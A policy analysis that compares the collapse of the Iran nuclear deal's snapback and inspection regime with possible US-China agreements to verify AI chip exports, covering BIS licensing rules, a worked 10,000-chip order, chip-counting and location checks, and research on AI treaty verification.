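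The committee had no chair either. The Council normally agrees on the chairs of all its committees together, and the dispute over this one prevented an agreement for 2026, even for committees that had nothing to do with Iran. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that the chair had still not been chosen.

The other members could still hold public meetings, because no veto applies to procedural votes. In March the United States, as the Council's president, put the committee on the agenda. Russia and China forced a vote and lost 11 to 2. The Council met again in June and September, and members repeated their positions.

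The Panel of Experts had a one-year mandate, due to expire on 27 September 2026, while the committee has no end date. The United States proposed extending the panel's mandate by a year. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that on 17 September eleven members voted in favour and Russia and China vetoed the draft. The Council had never appointed the experts, so the veto ended a panel that had done no work. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said the panel would have "shined the light" on prohibited defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. The Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the draft had no legal basis. Both statements fit their governments' interests, since Britain accuses Russia of using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine, which would make Russia an obvious subject for the experts.

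The United States then began to look for a substitute. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 1 October) describes an American plan for a multilateral monitoring body. A recent model is the monitoring team that the United States and ten other countries set up outside the UN after Russia vetoed the panel on North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but it cannot add names to the UN's list, and Russia and China have no reason to accept its findings.

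### Did the threat deter Iran or drive it out?

Iran's compliance until mid-2019 is weak evidence that the threat of restored sanctions deterred it, because Iran was also earning money from the deal for most of that period. The later record is more informative, because Iran exceeded one limit after another and enriched uranium to 60% for four years while the E3 could have restored sanctions within weeks.

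The threat of snapback may have affected the pace of Iran's breaches. Rouhani's government moved gradually, which made it awkward for the E3 to call any one step the breach that justified ending the deal. In January 2020 its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, also warned that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the Europeans took the matter to the Security Council. By then American sanctions had already driven away most of Iran's foreign trade, so UN sanctions could reduce it little further.

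The E3 acted when the power to restore UN sanctions was about to expire, so they had to either carry out a threat that had not worked or let it lapse and get nothing in return. Their notice did not cause the main losses of monitoring, which had already happened in 2021, 2022 and June 2025.

The E3 did lose the Cairo arrangement by restoring the sanctions. Iran signed it twelve days into the 30-day period, so the threat of sanctions probably helped bring it about. Once the sanctions were back, Iran had lost its main reason to carry it out. The six-month extension would have tested whether Iran meant to carry it out, and would apparently have let the E3 keep the power to restore sanctions until April 2026. But Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed plants during the 30 days, when it had most to gain from doing so.

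In November 2026 Russia, China and Iran set out conditions for the return of inspectors: an end to hostilities, the removal of all threats, and guarantees against further attacks (Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*). They did not ask for an end to UN sanctions. That fits the view that the attacks did more to keep inspectors out than snapback did, although governments that regard the sanctions as void would be unlikely to ask for them to be lifted.

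## What does the Iranian case suggest for agreements on AI chips?

The Security Council first imposed controls on Iran's purchases by order. The controls then became a procedure that Iran helped to run, and governments that accept snapback now treat them as orders again. American controls on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI systems, resemble the Council's early orders because Washington writes the rules alone and China objects to them. Some researchers have asked whether such controls could also become checks that both countries accept.

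### Chip controls in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

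President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). Five weeks later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

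Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad. A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop them from getting round the controls this way (BIS, 2026). The table combines the two rules with BIS's May guidance, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes. "Chinese-owned" here covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The same limits apply to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

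| Sale | Rule |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips, shipped from the United States to a buyer in China | Licence, decided case by case |
| More powerful chips to China | Licence, normally refused |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company outside China | Licence, normally refused |
| Advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP | Licence, unless the computing only recommends products or content |
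| Advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or the United Arab Emirates | Licence, with exceptions for some American-owned or pre-approved buyers |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H200 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

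The exporter is mainly responsible for checking users. It has to find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers and whether any of them are Chinese-owned. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre that fails to answer therefore loses its chips, whereas in the Iranian channel a government's silence counted as agreement to a sale. Some host countries are starting to collect information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

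Visits to buyers in China depend on the Chinese government. Under an understanding of 2004, American officials ask China's commerce ministry to arrange them.

According to licence figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November, companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,000 (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

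### What the two governments are discussing

Chips were not on the public agenda when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned them. The official talks are about how AI systems behave. In September the two leaders agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military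 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Neither side can yet check these promises. Even for the safety channel, officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

### Turning licences into agreed checks

An application for an American chip licence must already include much of what an inspector would want to know, including the number and model of the chips, the building they are going to, and that building's security and remote users. But the information goes only to Washington, and a Chinese buyer who supplies it accurately may still be refused. Under an agreed system, both governments would settle in advance what a buyer must disclose and what checks it must allow. A sale that met the terms would go ahead unless somebody gave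 a reason to stop it. The Security Council made a similar change for Iran in 2015, when it replaced a near-total ban on dual-use goods with a review in which approval was the default.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed comparison with nuclear inspections. It considers rules on training large AI models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. One such rule would require training to stop if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level. To enforce these rules, inspectors would need to know where the chips were. Baker divides this work into detecting attempts to send chips to undeclared places, to run them there, and to tamper with chips at known places. Inspectors in Iran had similar concerns about rotors leaving a workshop, a hidden enrichment plant, and changes to the pipes at Natanz.

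Baker concludes that the difficulties could be reduced to a level that governments have managed before, but only with substantial preparation. Engineers would need affordable ways to check a chip's work without exposing its owner's data or software, and governments would need to start with a limited system that they could extend quickly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and four colleagues listed six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They also warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

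No government has publicly offered such an exchange. A worked order shows how much of it already exists.

### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H200 chips for a data centre in Guizhou, in south-west China. They would fill 1,250 servers and draw about 13 megawatts at full load, before cooling. At 40% of their rated speed, they could do 10²⁵ operations in about four weeks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that many operations poses a systemic risk.

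| Step | Evidence that exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List | American performance limits, which the H200 meets | Limits that China or other exporting countries have agreed |
| Applicant | A seller that names the buyer and reports its shipments | A government that puts the sale to other governments |
| Certificate | The seller's statements, the buyer's description of its customer checks, an American laboratory test | A Chinese commitment about who will use the chips remotely |
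| Clock | Time limits for American departments | A date after which the sale goes ahead if nobody objects |
| Vote | The views of American departments | A say for China or anyone else |
| Check on site | A description of the building's security | A dependable right to count the chips and see who uses them |

**The list.** The January rule also caps exports of each model to China at half the processing power that American customers have received, so an order of 10,000 chips requires at least 20,000 already shipped in the United States. Earlier sales to China count toward the cap. BIS can change these rules on its own, while the nuclear lists belonged to a group that included all six of Iran's negotiating partners. One member can block updates to an agreed list, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) records accusations that Russia did this in the Wassenaar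 Arrangement, an export control group for arms and dual-use goods. A list of AI chips would need frequent updates. It would also encourage companies to design chips that fall just under its limits, as Nvidia did with the H20 under the American limits of 2023.

The seller must certify that the chips are not for military use, list any remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and pass on the buyer's procedures for screening customers. American rules have long required an end-user statement from China's commerce ministry for larger orders of licensed goods, but the January rule does not make any Chinese official responsible for the data centre's customers.

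The chip rule contains a condition much like the promise about replicas in Iran's certificates. The data centre may not pass on model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI system, to users the licence does not name. Copying a centrifuge takes a workshop and months of work, but someone can copy weights onto a disk in minutes without moving the chips.

The promise of civilian use is also hard to interpret. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have Chinese military backing, yet BIS approved chips for all four. The working group that reviewed Iran's purchases faced the same problem with companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

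**Deadlines and votes.** A 1995 US executive order gives departments 90 days to settle a licence application. If the Commerce Department consults another department and gets no reply within 30 days, that department is treated as having no objection. This resembles the Iranian channel, except that all the voters belong to the same government. The rule doesn't help the seller if the Commerce Department itself is slow.

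A review by several governments would be manageable. BIS expected its January rule to add about 100 applications a year, because one application can cover thousands of chips. The Iranian procurement channel handled 42 proposals in its first three years.

An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. This confirms what the seller is exporting but doesn't show what happens in Guizhou. BIS says it will confirm the seller's statements by any methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule gives it no new right to enter the building there.

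Counting the chips would be relatively easy if inspectors could get in. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* chips picked at random will all be present is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 750 of the 10,000 were missing, the number that matches the American threshold for data centres, checking 39 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the buyer doesn't know in advance which chips the inspectors will pick, and if the inspectors can verify each chip's identity.

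Response times could also help verify a chip's location remotely. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so if a chip answers a trusted server after a round trip of *t* seconds, it is no more than 300,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres away. A reply within five milliseconds puts it within 750 km. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that uses such delays. For the Guizhou order, somebody would have to run a trusted server near Guizhou, and both governments would have to trust its operator.

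Knowing where the chips are would tell an inspector less than knowing where Iran's imports were. A milling machine in the declared factory can make parts for a weapons plant elsewhere only if someone delivers them, but a military laboratory could use all 10,000 chips over a network without moving them from the declared building. An inspector would need records of who had used the chips, and probably some way to test what the chips had computed.

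### Where the comparison is weak

Iran was one country under inspection by far more powerful ones. None of the six powers had to open its own nuclear plants in return, although Russia and China could block new UN measures on Iran's behalf. China is very unlikely to accept a one-way arrangement from its main rival, and it would ask to count American chips too. The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons are the closer model, because each side inspected the other.

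Mutual inspection gives each side a way to respond that Iran never had, because a government that shuts out inspectors can expect to lose its own access. But the recent record of such treaties is poor. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could confirm that the other was doing so. The Iran deal had other governments that could keep it going after one left. A bilateral chip agreement would have none unless it was widened to include countries such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply chip-making machines or memory.

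Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, and very few factories make the most advanced ones. The operators of those factories know how many chips they have made, while the IAEA had to rely on Iran's own declaration for its first inventory of centrifuge rotors. The starting count would still be a problem in China, which has bought or smuggled in chips for years. Any chips missed in that count should matter less over time, because an AI chip becomes outdated within several years, while uranium enriched to 60% is just as useful after a decade.

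Chips also leave no trace like the uranium dust at Turquzabad, so a warehouse that once held servers looks like any other. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity and cooling, which can help outsiders find it while it is running. Several small sites would be harder to notice.

The most serious gap is that AI chips have no equivalent of the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb. Physics largely determines that amount for uranium-235, but nobody knows how many chips it takes to make a dangerous AI system, and the number falls as programmers find more efficient methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100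 chips, while the American rule for data centres starts at about 750. At 40% of rated speed, 16 such chips would need about fifty years to do 10²⁵ operations, and 750 would need about 13 months. Both thresholds are reasonable, but they address different fears, and the two governments would have to agree on which fear they shared.

A data centre also gives less warning than Natanz, where inspectors could watch the pipes, because it can switch from recommending videos to training a model by running different software. The November rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendations if the exporter files an online report, and nothing in the building would reveal a false report.

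China can make AI chips at home, as Iran could make IR-1 centrifuges. Huawei already sells its own, which a register of imported American chips would miss. The equivalent of the cameras in Iran's rotor workshops would be foreign monitors at Chinese chip factories, and presumably at factories that supply American companies. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, set a precedent by letting each side keep inspectors permanently at certain of the other's missile plants. Wasil and colleagues note that New START dropped this, perhaps because of the cost and greater trust between the two sides. Chipmaking machines may be easier to watch. Advanced chip factories need lithography equipment, as rotor workshops needed flow-forming machines, and only a handful of suppliers make it.

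Sceptics' strongest objection is that AI has wide civilian uses. Horowitz and Kahn argued in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that a system built around material for one kind of weapon suits a general-purpose technology badly. Iran's experience partly supports them, since the deal's procurement channel dealt mostly with car factories. Baker's proposal avoids part of the objection by covering only training on thousands of chips, which few organisations do. It would not cover smaller systems or the use of models that are already trained.

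### How researchers on AI have read the deal

Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the deal "did not fully dissolve" after the American withdrawal, and that efforts to bring the United States back continued. That was a fair description until 2025. They studied five agreements and concluded that verification is essential and that sharing benefits encourages countries to take part. The Iranian record fits both conclusions, but also shows that good verification and large benefits together may not keep every party in an agreement.

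Baker's study covers the period before the collapse and deals with Iran only in an appendix, alongside the 1994 accord with North Korea. He finds that the strongest inspection system in each of three groups of nuclear treaties has had no known major failure. For countries without nuclear weapons, that system is ordinary safeguards plus the Additional Protocol, and the deal's first years are consistent with his finding. However, he was asking whether inspectors detect violations, whereas Iran stopped applying the Protocol and, as far as anyone knows, had not defeated it through concealment.

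Most of what inspectors did in Iran was ordinary IAEA practice applied more intensively. The negotiators could write the deal in two years partly because Iran was already under safeguards and trained inspectors existed. Chips have no established inspection practice to build on, which supports Baker's advice to begin with a modest system. He observes that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. Access can also shrink, as it did in Iran in 2006 and 2021.

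### Four lessons about trust

The United States left the Iran deal without claiming that Iran had breached the nuclear limits, and its chip policy has been no steadier. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it that May. BIS then eased sales to China in January 2026 and tightened control of Chinese computing abroad in November. Holland & Knight report that, in the introduction to the latest rule, BIS says an older control had always covered some arrangements that companies had thought legal, and invites those companies to report themselves. By contrast, the restored UN sanctions on Iran exempted contracts that companies had already signed.

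The best reply is that chips, unlike a waiver on oil sales, cannot be withdrawn once they are installed. A buyer who feared an American exit could insist on early delivery, and the seller could insist on small lots. The 10,000 chips could ship in fourteen lots of about 715, all below the 750-chip mark, with each lot counted before the next ships. Either side could then leave the deal having risked only one lot. This arrangement favors the buyer, because the seller's influence shrinks with every delivery, but the buyer would still depend on American software updates and, after several years, on replacement chips.

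Benefits would be easier to check than they were for Iran, which had to work out why banks were turning it down, whereas a government can count the chips that arrive. It should count arrivals rather than permits, because the American records of approvals for more than 879,000 chips are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). China would also want to know that the chips had no hidden functions. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, two months after American lawmakers proposed compulsory location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its products contained any back doors. Tests by a laboratory that must have its headquarters in the United States are unlikely to reassure Beijing, but Chinese engineers could test chips from the same sample.

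A sceptic could answer that reliable figures would settle complaints about delivery but, as with the Iran deal, would not give a government a reason to stay in the agreement.

Iran now keeps inspectors out, citing the risk that inspection data could guide an attack. Writing on AI already raises a similar risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give one of them dominance, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. A register of large chip clusters would help anyone planning such sabotage. Baker replies that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites.

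His reply is strong for two countries that can both retaliate. The Soviet Union could disclose its bases because attacking them would have meant nuclear war, but Iran had no such protection. For China and the United States, the more likely danger is that monitoring equipment would give the other side's intelligence services a way into a data centre's network, as the eavesdropping through UN monitoring equipment in Iraq suggests. Devices that both sides had designed and taken apart would reduce that danger. Inspectors could also report totals without addresses, as the IAEA could in Iran.

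Threats over chips can also hurt the country making the threats. Iran responded to pressure by cutting back inspections, and China has more to withhold than Iran did. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, and that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Pressure on imports also gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips American licences don't cover.

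Threats have sometimes worked, however. Iran signed the Cairo arrangement during the countdown to snapback. In October 2022 BIS warned that it would restrict buyers whose governments blocked its visits, and China then allowed some overdue checks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China now needs to stop the "spiral" of export controls, which would give Washington something to bargain with. The BIS warning threatened one company at a time and gave its government weeks to respond, while snapback restored all UN sanctions at once. In a chip agreement, the equivalent of the smaller threat would be to withhold the next batch of chips until inspectors had counted the last one.
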